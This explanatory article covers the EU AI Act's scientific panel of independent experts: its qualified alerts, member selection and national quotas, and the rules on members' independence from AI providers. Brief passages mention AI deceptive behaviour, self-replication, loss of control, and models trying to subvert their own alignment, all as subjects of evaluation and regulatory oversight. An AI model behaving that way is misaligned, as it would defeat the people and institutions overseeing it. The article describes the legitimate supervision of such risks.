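# The EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts and its qualified alerts

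## What the panel is and the rules it serves

The scientific panel of independent experts is an advisory body under the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, and says most of them work in academia. They advise the Commission and national authorities on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their most distinctive power is to issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning to the Commission's AI Office that a particular model may pose a risk across the Union, or may belong in the class of models whose providers have extra duties. The Commission, not the panel, decides whether to fine a provider, order changes to a model or take one off the market.

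Most of the AI Act concerns products. It bans certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. General-purpose models have a chapter of their own, Chapter V. One such model can sit inside a great many products, and a fault in the model travels with it. The supervisors differ too. National authorities oversee most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, a rule that recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* restates. (The Digital Omnibus on AI is the law that amended the Act in July 2026.)

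### Models and systemic risk

In the Act, a model is the trained component, and an AI system is the thing people use, such as a chatbot. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, contains the definitions. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into many different systems or applications. The definition applies whether the provider distributes the model as files anyone can download or as a paid service. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

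Release has a wide meaning, however. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats a provider as having placed a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company with a very capable model therefore cannot count on keeping it outside the Act by using it only in-house, at least where that use takes place in the Union. This reading rests on a recital, though, and recitals help interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

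Under Article 3(65), a risk is "systemic" only if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it. Under this wording, if a fraudster could do the same damage with a small, old model, the risk is not systemic, however large the damage, because it does not depend on capabilities that only the best models have.

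High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard changes as models improve. One of the most advanced models of 2024 may fall well short of it two years later, and applying the definition requires knowing what the best models can do at the time. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training compute). Apart from this presumption, classification is a technical judgement, one of the matters on which the panel advises.

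### What providers owe

A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. The rules apply to providers based in any country, including the United States and China.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the opening of Article 53, which requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers must also supply information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The online guide *EU AI Act* also lists duties to comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content.

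Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties are harder to supervise than those in Article 53. An official can see whether a document exists and has complete headings, but checking a provider's assessment of how dangerous its model is requires someone who could make a similar one. Fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online copy of the Act.

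### Four bodies with similar names

The AI Office supervises the providers and takes the decisions. It can request information and documents, evaluate a model and request measures from its provider, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a widely used website on the Act. Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and the Act's references to the AI Office must be read as references to the Commission. A qualified alert therefore goes from people whom the Commission appointed to the Commission itself. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) (the Implementing Regulation), which sets the panel's composition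 and procedures.

The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and coordinates how they apply the Act. The European Commission's *Article 90*, the official online text of the provision on alerts, requires the AI Office to inform the Board before it uses its powers to assess the matter raised in an alert, and to inform it of any measures. The Office does not need the Board's consent.

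The advisory forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, is the body for stakeholders. Its members come from academia, civil society and industry, including start-ups. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the standardisation bodies have permanent roles. The forum differs from the panel in its members and subjects, although the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the press release that announced both bodies, describes each as a source of independent technical expertise. The forum advises the AI Board as well as the Commission on a broad range of issues under the Act, including standards and implementation problems, while the panel concentrates on general-purpose models.

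Members of the scientific panel sit in a personal capacity. They represent no employer, country or sector, and they may not delegate their responsibilities. Under Article 68(4), they may neither "seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their work for the panel (Future of Life Institute, *Article 68*). An employee of a model provider can therefore represent industry in the forum but cannot sit on the panel. Of the three advisory bodies, only the panel can issue a qualified alert.

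### The panel's tasks

Recital 151 of the Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 151*, gives two reasons for having a panel. It is to support enforcement, above all the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models, and it is to serve as a pool of experts on whom member states can draw where their own authorities lack capacity. Article 68(3) turns these aims into a list of tasks:

- alerting the AI Office, under Article 90, to possible systemic risks at Union level from general-purpose models;
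- helping to develop tools and methods, benchmarks among them, for evaluating the capabilities of models and systems;
- advising on which general-purpose models belong in the systemic-risk class;
- advising on the classification of general-purpose models and systems more broadly;
- contributing to other tools and templates;
- supporting market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems on their countries' markets, when they ask for help;
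- supporting market surveillance across borders, without prejudice to the powers of the national authorities;
- assisting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission reviews a disputed national measure against an AI system.

The list of the panel's tasks is open-ended, because the words "in particular" come before it. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation also gives individual members tasks that are not on the list. The Commission can appoint a member to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the AI Office decides to act on an alert, a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

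Nearly all of this work is advice and support. The alert is different because it has its own legal form and procedure. Members can also start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office, although the Implementing Regulation lets them take up other tasks on their own initiative too.

### The dates, and what changed in 2026

The rules came into effect in stages, and the panel arrived late in the sequence.

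| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the Implementing Regulation |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of general-purpose model providers begin to apply, as does the chapter on governance, which contains Article 68 |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the panel |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
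| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin to apply, together with Article 90 |

Providers therefore had duties for ten months before the AI Office had a panel to advise it on them. Article 68, in Chapter VII of the Act, also began to apply a year before Article 90. Article 90 is in Chapter IX, which applied only from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The panel existed for two months before the article on alerts applied. Fines for model providers also started on 2 August 2026. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that providers that had put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to bring it into line.

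The Digital Omnibus did not change the panel's mandate. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not amend Articles 68 and 90, or Articles 51 to 55, which govern classification and the providers' duties. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the legislators did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. They did replace one paragraph of Article 69, on member states' access to the experts. Member states may have to pay fees for the panel's help, and the new paragraph ties the rate to what the Commission pays the experts.

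Other amendments affect the panel indirectly. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement but does not override the budgetary procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum. The AI Office also gained exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and over those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can inspect business premises and appoint independent external experts and auditors. This gives it a source of outside expertise besides the panel, at least for systems, and the new provisions do not oblige it to consult the panel first. The legislators also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so much of the work for which national authorities might want the panel's help has probably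 yet to arise.

The Commission still decides what happens after an alert. According to Recital 163, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers once it has received one. Under the Implementing Regulation, the AI Office evaluates the alert and then either launches measures or closes it, and the panel has no vote on which. An alert may add little if the AI Office already knows what the panel knows, but if the Office lacks that information or hesitates to act on it, a reasoned warning from a majority of 60 specialists could add a good deal to the EU's supervision of frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

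## How the 60 members were chosen

Selecting the panel took almost a year. The Commission opened a public call for experts on 16 June 2025, closed it on 14 September and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026.

The European Commission alone selects the members. It must consult the AI Board on the number of members, but the Board has no formal say over who they are. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation, the number depends on the expected workload and the expertise needed, and may not exceed 60. The Commission chose the maximum for the first term.

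### The call for experts

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, and independence from any provider of AI systems or models. Accepting equivalent experience is useful in this field because some people who test frontier models learned to do it at small organisations rather than in doctoral programmes.

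Candidates also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, for example through benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task;
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use;
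- technical measures against risk, such as filters, safety training and watermarks for AI-generated content, and the company policies that go with them;
- risks from misuse and deployment, among them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, manipulation of whole populations, loss of control, discrimination and threats to fundamental rights;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws;
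- the security of the providers themselves, above all against the leak or theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- emergent risks, which include deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build more capable AI);
- measuring the computing power used in training, and checking what providers report about it.

This list is narrower than the one in the Implementing Regulation, which also mentions expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. The Commission explained in the call that it wanted expertise on general-purpose models because the rules on them were starting to apply. Fundamental rights appear in two of the eight areas, but applied sectors have no area of their own. A specialist in AI for medical imaging or recruitment could join the panel only by qualifying under one of the eight areas, although national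 authorities may ask the panel for help with such products.

Each candidate needed expertise in only one area, and the Commission reserved no seats for any area, so the panel's coverage depended on the combination of candidates it chose. The Commission's public page on the panel lists the areas but not the number of members who work in each. The panel's early agenda gives some idea of which expertise is in demand. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed in November 2026 how to scope their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, CBRN risks and loss of control. Much of this falls under the fourth area in the call. Compute measurement is not among the subjects, even though the Act uses a compute figure to determine which models are presumed to pose systemic risk.

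Applicants had to submit a statement of motivation of up to two pages, a CV of preferably no more than four, and a declaration of interests. The Commission would reject anyone who left the declaration incomplete. Candidates could add a statement from a public authority in their country vouching for their expertise. This let governments support a candidate, though they had no right to nominate one. Applications could be in any official EU language, but the panel generally works in English.

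Members receive no salary, but the Commission pays them when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested, and it reimburses their travel. Applicants had to expect to earn most of their income elsewhere, which probably favoured people with a university post or a steady employer.

Hundreds of people applied to join the panel, according to Kai Zenner (2025) in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Some of the interest came from people who work on the risks of advanced AI. A forum post, *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, urged them to apply and presented the panel as the kind of technical input into regulation that many of them had wanted.

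Candidates who met the criteria but did not get a seat went onto a reserve list, which is valid for the panel's two-year term. If the Commission dismisses a member, it appoints a replacement from this list or, if necessary, issues a new call. The Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to publish the names of appointed members but not the reserve list, so outsiders cannot compare the members with the other qualified candidates.

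### The nationality arithmetic

The quotas apply to the 27 EU members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the three European Free Trade Association (EFTA) states in the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them. Each of these 30 states should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three. Together, their nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the members.

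At least four-fifths of the panel's 60 members, or 48, must be nationals of the 30 states. Each state must have at least one seat, which accounts for 30 members, so at least 18 more must be second or third nationals of those states. At most 12 seats can go to people from the rest of the world. The Commission could also fill those 12 with nationals of the 30 states, since the limit of three per state allows up to 90.

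The three rules are not equally strict. The minimum of one member per state applies only if an applicant from that state meets the criteria and the Commission can still cover the relevant areas of expertise. The four-fifths minimum has no exceptions. It is less clear whether the maximum of three has any. Article 3(4) sets it in the same sentence as the minimum of one, so on a literal reading the Commission could appoint a fourth German if it could not otherwise cover, say, cyber risk. Recital 4 suggests that it could not, because it states the limit of three "in any event". The question has not mattered so far, as the comparison with the European Commission's list of members shows.

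| | Rule | Members appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals of the EU and the three EEA-EFTA states | at least 48 | 49 (47 EU, 1 Norway, 1 Iceland) |
| Nationals of all other countries | at most 12 | 11 |
| EU member states with a national on the panel | all 27, if there are suitable candidates | 27 |
| EEA-EFTA states with a national on the panel | all 3, if there are suitable candidates | 2 |
| Most nationals from any one of the 30 states | 3 | 3 |

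Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three members. Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania have two each, and the other 14 EU states have one each. The 11 outsiders are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians, and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 states without a member on the panel. This is lawful if no suitable person applied, which is plausible because the country has only about 40,000 inhabitants. The Commission gives no reason on its page.

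Swiss nationals do not count towards the four-fifths, because Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA. Zenner counted them, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) contains the same loose wording, "EU or EFTA". Including Switzerland changes the count by one seat on the current panel, which satisfies the rule either way.

Article 3 refers to "nationals" but has no rule for people with dual nationality, and the Commission's list gives only one country per member. A person with French and Canadian citizenship could presumably fill either a French place or one of the 12 others, so the Commission has some discretion.

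The Commission also has more freedom when replacing a member who leaves. In the original selection it had to "ensure" the geographical spread, subject to the conditions above, but for a replacement it need only "aim to ensure" it. If Malta's only member resigned and the reserve list contained no other Maltese candidate, the Commission could choose someone from another country for the rest of the term.

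The rule on gender is less strict than the rules on nationality and does not guarantee any particular share. The Commission must ensure balance "to the extent possible", and must prefer the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified. The Commission's page has no breakdown by gender. Judging by first names, about two-fifths of the members appear to be women, though names are an imperfect guide.

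### Who the members are

According to the European Commission's page, the members outside academia work for bodies linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. In June 2026 the Commission said the panel as a whole had experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society.

Many of the academics know one another's work through a few networks. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counted ten of its affiliates among the 60. They include Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University and Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German institute for information security. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former staff members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are on the panel. José Hernández-Orallo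 is in both groups, so together they account for 14 members, nearly a quarter of the panel. The selection rules spread seats across countries but not across institutions or schools of thought.

Among the members from outside universities, those who evaluate AI models are the most relevant to the panel's work on frontier models. Marius Hobbhahn of Germany co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave of the United Kingdom co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation (CAIS, 2026). The best-known member is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

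Members' nationalities don't reliably show where they work. At least five of the 47 EU nationals hold posts at universities outside the EU. Greece's only member, Haralambos Mouratidis, directs a data-science institute in England, as the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) reports. Ireland's only member works at Cambridge, as do Hernández-Orallo, who is Spanish, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who is Italian. Another Italian, Alessandro Abate, is at Oxford. Three of the 12 places for outsiders went to researchers with positions in Germany. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* announced the appointment of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who are nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China. All three have positions at the institute, though Jin also works at the University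 of Toronto.

Under the law, panel members do not represent countries, although ELLIS listed each of its ten researchers as "representing" one.

### The dispute over national quotas

Member states influenced the quotas. The Commission needed their approval for the Implementing Regulation, and Zenner wrote that governments used this to press for places for their own nationals. He runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and took part in the technical-level negotiations on the Act. His article expressed a personal view and appeared about seven weeks after applications closed, while the Commission was still choosing the members.

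Zenner objected that advanced AI is a young field with few real experts. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to help Europe deal with it. He thought earlier European expert groups had consisted of AI generalists who were closer to policy debates than to the technology, with mixed results. He wanted specialists instead: researchers with a record of scrutinising the industry's claims, evaluators who had tested models from outside the leading companies, and people in their twenties and thirties with the time and skill to do the work themselves. If the rules stayed the same, he urged the Commission to use the exception for expertise and not to trust governments' recommendations blindly.

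The Act requires fair geographical representation on the panel, and the Commission had to define what that meant. Quotas have the advantage that anyone can check whether they have been met. Selecting on research record alone might also have concentrated the seats in a few countries with strong universities. The panel is supposed to help national authorities that lack their own experts, and those authorities are likely to be in the countries that such a selection would leave out. Quotas also have a political advantage, because a warning about a model has consequences in every member state, and a government may take it more seriously if the largest states do not appear to dominate the panel.

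Part of this case depends on members knowing their own countries' institutions, which a rule based on nationality does not guarantee. A Greek professor in Essex may not know the Greek market surveillance authority. But choosing members by nationality rather than residence also weakens Zenner's objection, because a small country's pool of candidates then includes its nationals working at good laboratories abroad, and in AI there are many of them.

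The minimum of one member per country can have decided at most 16 of the 60 appointments. It can have mattered only where a country has a single member, because the Commission appointed more nationals than it had to everywhere else. Fourteen EU states, Norway and Iceland have a single member each. Some of these 16 members, one of whom is now the chair, would surely have been appointed anyway.

The four-fifths floor seems to have had little effect on the selection. The Commission appointed 11 outsiders, one fewer than the 12 allowed, though it may have kept the last place free for later replacements. The floor could still have shaped its choices if it set out from the start to stay below the limit.

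The limit of three members per country, which Zenner did not discuss, may have excluded more expertise than either of the other rules. Seven countries reached it, including Germany and France, which have large research communities. If the fourth-best German candidate was stronger than the only candidate from a smaller state, the limit kept the stronger one out. It is impossible to tell how often this happened without the reserve list.

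On the main point, the outcome is better than Zenner feared. The panel includes the independent evaluators he asked for and leading researchers from inside and outside Europe, and both Malta and Cyprus have a member. The quotas did not keep frontier expertise off the panel, but they may have diluted it. This would matter more for the panel's votes than for its research, because the Commission can pick the two or three most suitable people for a given task, while an alert needs a majority of all members, whose votes count equally whether or not they have experience testing frontier models.

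### The chair and vice-chair

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, is a professor at the Cambridge centre that has two other staff members on the panel. Moës, from Belgium, has led The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Both were in post by 16 November 2026, when they joined the chair of the AI Board at a meeting of the advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

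Under Article 5 of the Implementing Regulation, the panel recommends two of its members by simple majority and the Commission appoints them. The majority is counted across all members, so on a panel of 60 a candidate needs 31 votes however many people take part. The advisory forum elected its own two co-chairs at the November meeting. Article 5 does not expressly oblige the Commission to accept the panel's recommendation, although rejecting it would be awkward because the panel's value rests on its independence. In this case the Commission accepted the recommendation.

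The chair has limited formal powers. The Commission must consult the chair when choosing which members will carry out a task, but it does not need the chair's agreement. Under Recital 6, the chair and the secretariat would appoint the rapporteur and contributors together, but Article 7 gives that decision to the Commission, and the article prevails. The chair can also ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with outside stakeholders if at least three members want one. A chair may serve at most two terms, whereas the Implementing Regulation does not limit how often the Commission can renew an ordinary member.

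## What independence requires of a member

Under the AI Act, only people who are independent of AI providers can join the scientific panel. The Act does not specify which ties a member may have, and the Commission's two documents explaining the rule differ by a few words. The difference matters most for people who test frontier models, because testing an unreleased model nearly always involves some agreement with the company that built it.

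### Independence, impartiality and objectivity

Article 68 requires independence, impartiality and objectivity. Independence concerns the jobs, contracts or money through which a provider could influence a member, and an official can check it before the member has done any work. Impartiality concerns the member's attitude to the companies involved, so someone who wants a particular company to succeed or fail is not impartial. Objectivity requires a member to apply the same standard of evidence to results they like and results they dislike. The Implementing Regulation explains only what independence requires, so the other two words presumably have their ordinary meanings.

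A person can be independent without being impartial, as with a professor who has never taken company money but has campaigned for a ban on one company's models. An OpenAI engineer might assess an OpenAI model completely fairly but would still not be independent. A member with no ties or grudges can still be less than objective if they trust their own benchmark too much.

Nobody can inspect a member's attitude directly, so it makes sense to have a separate rule about ties and to take appearances into account. The European Commission's declaration form defines a conflict of interest as an interest that may compromise a member's capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or that others could reasonably perceive as doing so.

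The rule mainly concerns independence from AI providers. Members have less protection from the Commission, which appoints them and can renew their terms or dismiss them. They must not take instructions from the Commission, but a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please its AI Office. The declaration of interests form has no specific heading for this incentive.

### The words "which could affect their independence"

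| Text | Requirement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 68(2)(b) | "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models" | not specified |
| Call for experts (2025) | no employment by a provider and no contract with one | from application to the end of the term |
| Implementing Regulation, Article 10(2) | no employment by a provider and no contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity" | the term of office |

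All three texts cover providers of AI systems as well as models, so the rule applies to far more than the frontier companies, including any firm that sells a tool for screening job applications.

The call bans members from having any job or contract with a provider. Article 10(2) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation has the same ban but adds a clause at the end, which lawyers could read in two ways. The clause may give the reason for the ban, namely that such ties could affect members' judgement. The comma before "which" supports this reading. Alternatively, the clause may limit the ban to jobs and contracts that could affect a member's judgement.

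The looser reading is probably right, at least for contracts. Anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude account has accepted the provider's terms and so has a contract with it. A flat ban would exclude a researcher for holding the account they use to study the model, and would presumably empty most of the panel. If the clause does limit the ban, it may permit:

- customer accounts and paid access to models on standard terms;
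- confidentiality agreements that a tester signs in order to examine an unreleased model;
- duties of confidentiality left over from a former job;
- a post at a university that happens to provide an AI system as a sideline.

The independence requirement is unlikely to permit paid consultancy or a share-option agreement with an AI company, because both give the member a financial reason to care how the company fares. Many other arrangements are less clear, such as a small fee for a day of adversarial testing, and depend on how the Commission judges their effect on the member.

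The call is not law, unlike the Implementing Regulation, but Article 3 lets it set the selection criteria, so the Commission could apply the flat ban when it chose the members. After appointment, however, the Commission's power to dismiss a member under Article 4 depends on the conditions in Article 10. A member who signed a small contract with a provider mid-term could argue that the contract did not affect their independence, and might well be right in law.

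Neither wording excludes former employees or sets a cooling-off period. In practice, the call created a short gap because it required candidates to be free of such ties when they applied. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, so any former provider employee who complied had left at least eight and a half months before the June 2026 appointments. The rule also does not stop a member from joining a provider the day after their term ends, although they would still have to keep confidential information secret.

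### The declaration of interests

The ban on jobs and contracts does not cover many ties a member may have to industry. The Commission deals with these through an eight-part declaration of interests in the panel's field of activity.

| Subject | What the member declares | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Work | jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, legal representation | past five years |
| Decision-making | a part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body | past five years |
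| Research support | grants, fellowships, sponsorship and non-monetary support, whether to the member or to their research entity | past five years |
| Investments | more than €10,000 in one entity, or at least 5% of its votes | current |
| Intellectual property | patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | current |
| Public positions | expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in official proceedings; posts in which the member represented interests or defended an opinion | past five years |
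| Close family | interests that could appear to undermine the member's independence | not specified |
| Other | anything else that could appear to undermine it | not specified |

The investment threshold applies to each entity separately. A member with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would have nothing to declare under that heading, though the catch-all heading at the end might still cover the total. Close family means a spouse or registered partner, children and parents, but not siblings or an unregistered partner who lives with the member. In a small field where many people know one another, the catch-all heading has to cover many other relationships.

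Members must update the declaration before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The form also covers upcoming activities, so a member who has accepted a job at Google should report it before starting. The Implementing Regulation does not require a new declaration every year.

The Commission's departments check the forms. For the selection, the AI Office also planned to search public sources, such as candidates' publications, for signs of conflicts. After appointment, the panel's secretariat identifies and manages conflicts. When someone answers "yes" to a question on the form, the departments decide whether the interest matters for the subject at hand. If it does, they can refuse the appointment or attach restrictions to it. They can exclude a member from certain meetings or from drafting an opinion, or require the member to abstain from a vote. The Commission must also consider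 possible conflicts whenever it picks members for a task.

If a member breaks the rules, the AI Office "may take all appropriate measures", including dismissal. Article 10 does not mention fines or specify what happens to an opinion or alert that a member with a conflict of interest worked on.

An abstention helps the provider as much as a vote against the alert, because an alert needs a majority of all the panel's members, or 31 votes out of 60. If ten members had to abstain because of ties to the provider, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%.

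The declarations are public but not easy to find. The European Commission publishes them with the members' biographies in one compiled document, while the panel's web page gives only names and nationalities. The call provided for technical measures to keep the forms out of search results, and for publication only while a member serves. Someone checking in 2029 which members had interests in a company at the time of a 2027 alert might find the forms gone.

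### Evaluators inside the companies

The cases below show how the rule applies to positions a member could hold. They name a member only if that member's employer has publicly disclosed the connection.

Organisations that evaluate frontier models need cooperation from the companies that develop them. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and such arrangements became much closer in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

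On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further and announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), sets its own test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

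Even without a veto, a developer can limit what evaluators publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

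OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot in which Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not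 met Altman's commitment.

Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the scientific panel, is the chief executive of Apollo Research, according to the website that carries Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Any member who worked for METR, Goodfire or Transluce would be in a similar position.

The ban on contracts does not clearly cover this position, because Article 10(2) concerns the expert's own contracts and the agreement with OpenAI is Apollo's. A chief executive is arguably hard to separate from his organisation, since he is responsible for maintaining the agreement, but the text does not mention an employer's contracts. The declaration fits better, because its heading on research support includes non-monetary support to a member's research entity, which seems to describe access to unreleased models. The agreement also came more than five months after the panel's appointment,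 so it is the kind of change that calls for an update to the declaration.

The ban could also apply because some evaluators offer their own software. Apollo promotes a tool called Watcher, and Transluce has one called Docent for analysing what AI agents do. If such a tool is an AI system under the Act and its maker has placed it on the EU market, the maker is a provider and its staff are a provider's employees. The rule's drafters are unlikely to have meant to exclude evaluators for this reason, and the Commission could avoid doing so by relying on the words "which could affect their independence".

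It is harder to say whether access makes a member dependent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent of Anthropic by the standards that apply to accountants. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would usually have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

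The last point is the most serious for the panel, because an organisation whose research depends on a company's permission has something to lose if its own chief executive votes for an alert about that company. Evaluators also have some incentive to report problems, since one that never found any would have little reason to exist, and METR did publish how much Anthropic had redacted. Apollo secured OpenAI's agreement that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights make it easier to see when a company is restricting an evaluator, but the evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

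Confidentiality may also prevent a member who has worked inside a company from telling the panel a fact that would justify an alert. If Anthropic can remove evidence from METR's published report, its agreement with METR presumably also prevents METR staff from taking that evidence to a panel of 60 experts. The member would then have to vote on a case while withholding part of what they know about it.

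The AI Office has begun work on a more exact standard, though for another purpose. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal for scoring the external evaluators of systemic-risk models. Experts from 19 organisations took part, and participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduced the workshop report on 21 October. The report expresses the Office's current views, including that evaluators should have the necessary skills and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

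This standard does not bind panel members, but it would help to decide which contracts "could affect" them. It concerns what a provider can do to the evaluator, whereas the ban in Article 10(2) is based on the legal form of the relationship. An evaluator whose organisation gets no money from OpenAI, but who works on its premises under its access rules, would do well on financial influence and less well on operational influence. That seems a fair description, and a sensible restriction would be to let such a member work on methods or on other companies' models, but not on the host company.

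Members' independence is already a practical question. The European Commission reported in November that the panel had supplied some of the questions in the AI Office's request to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent loss-of-control incidents. In its announcement, the Commission did not name the members who drafted them.

### Former employees, grants, donors and universities

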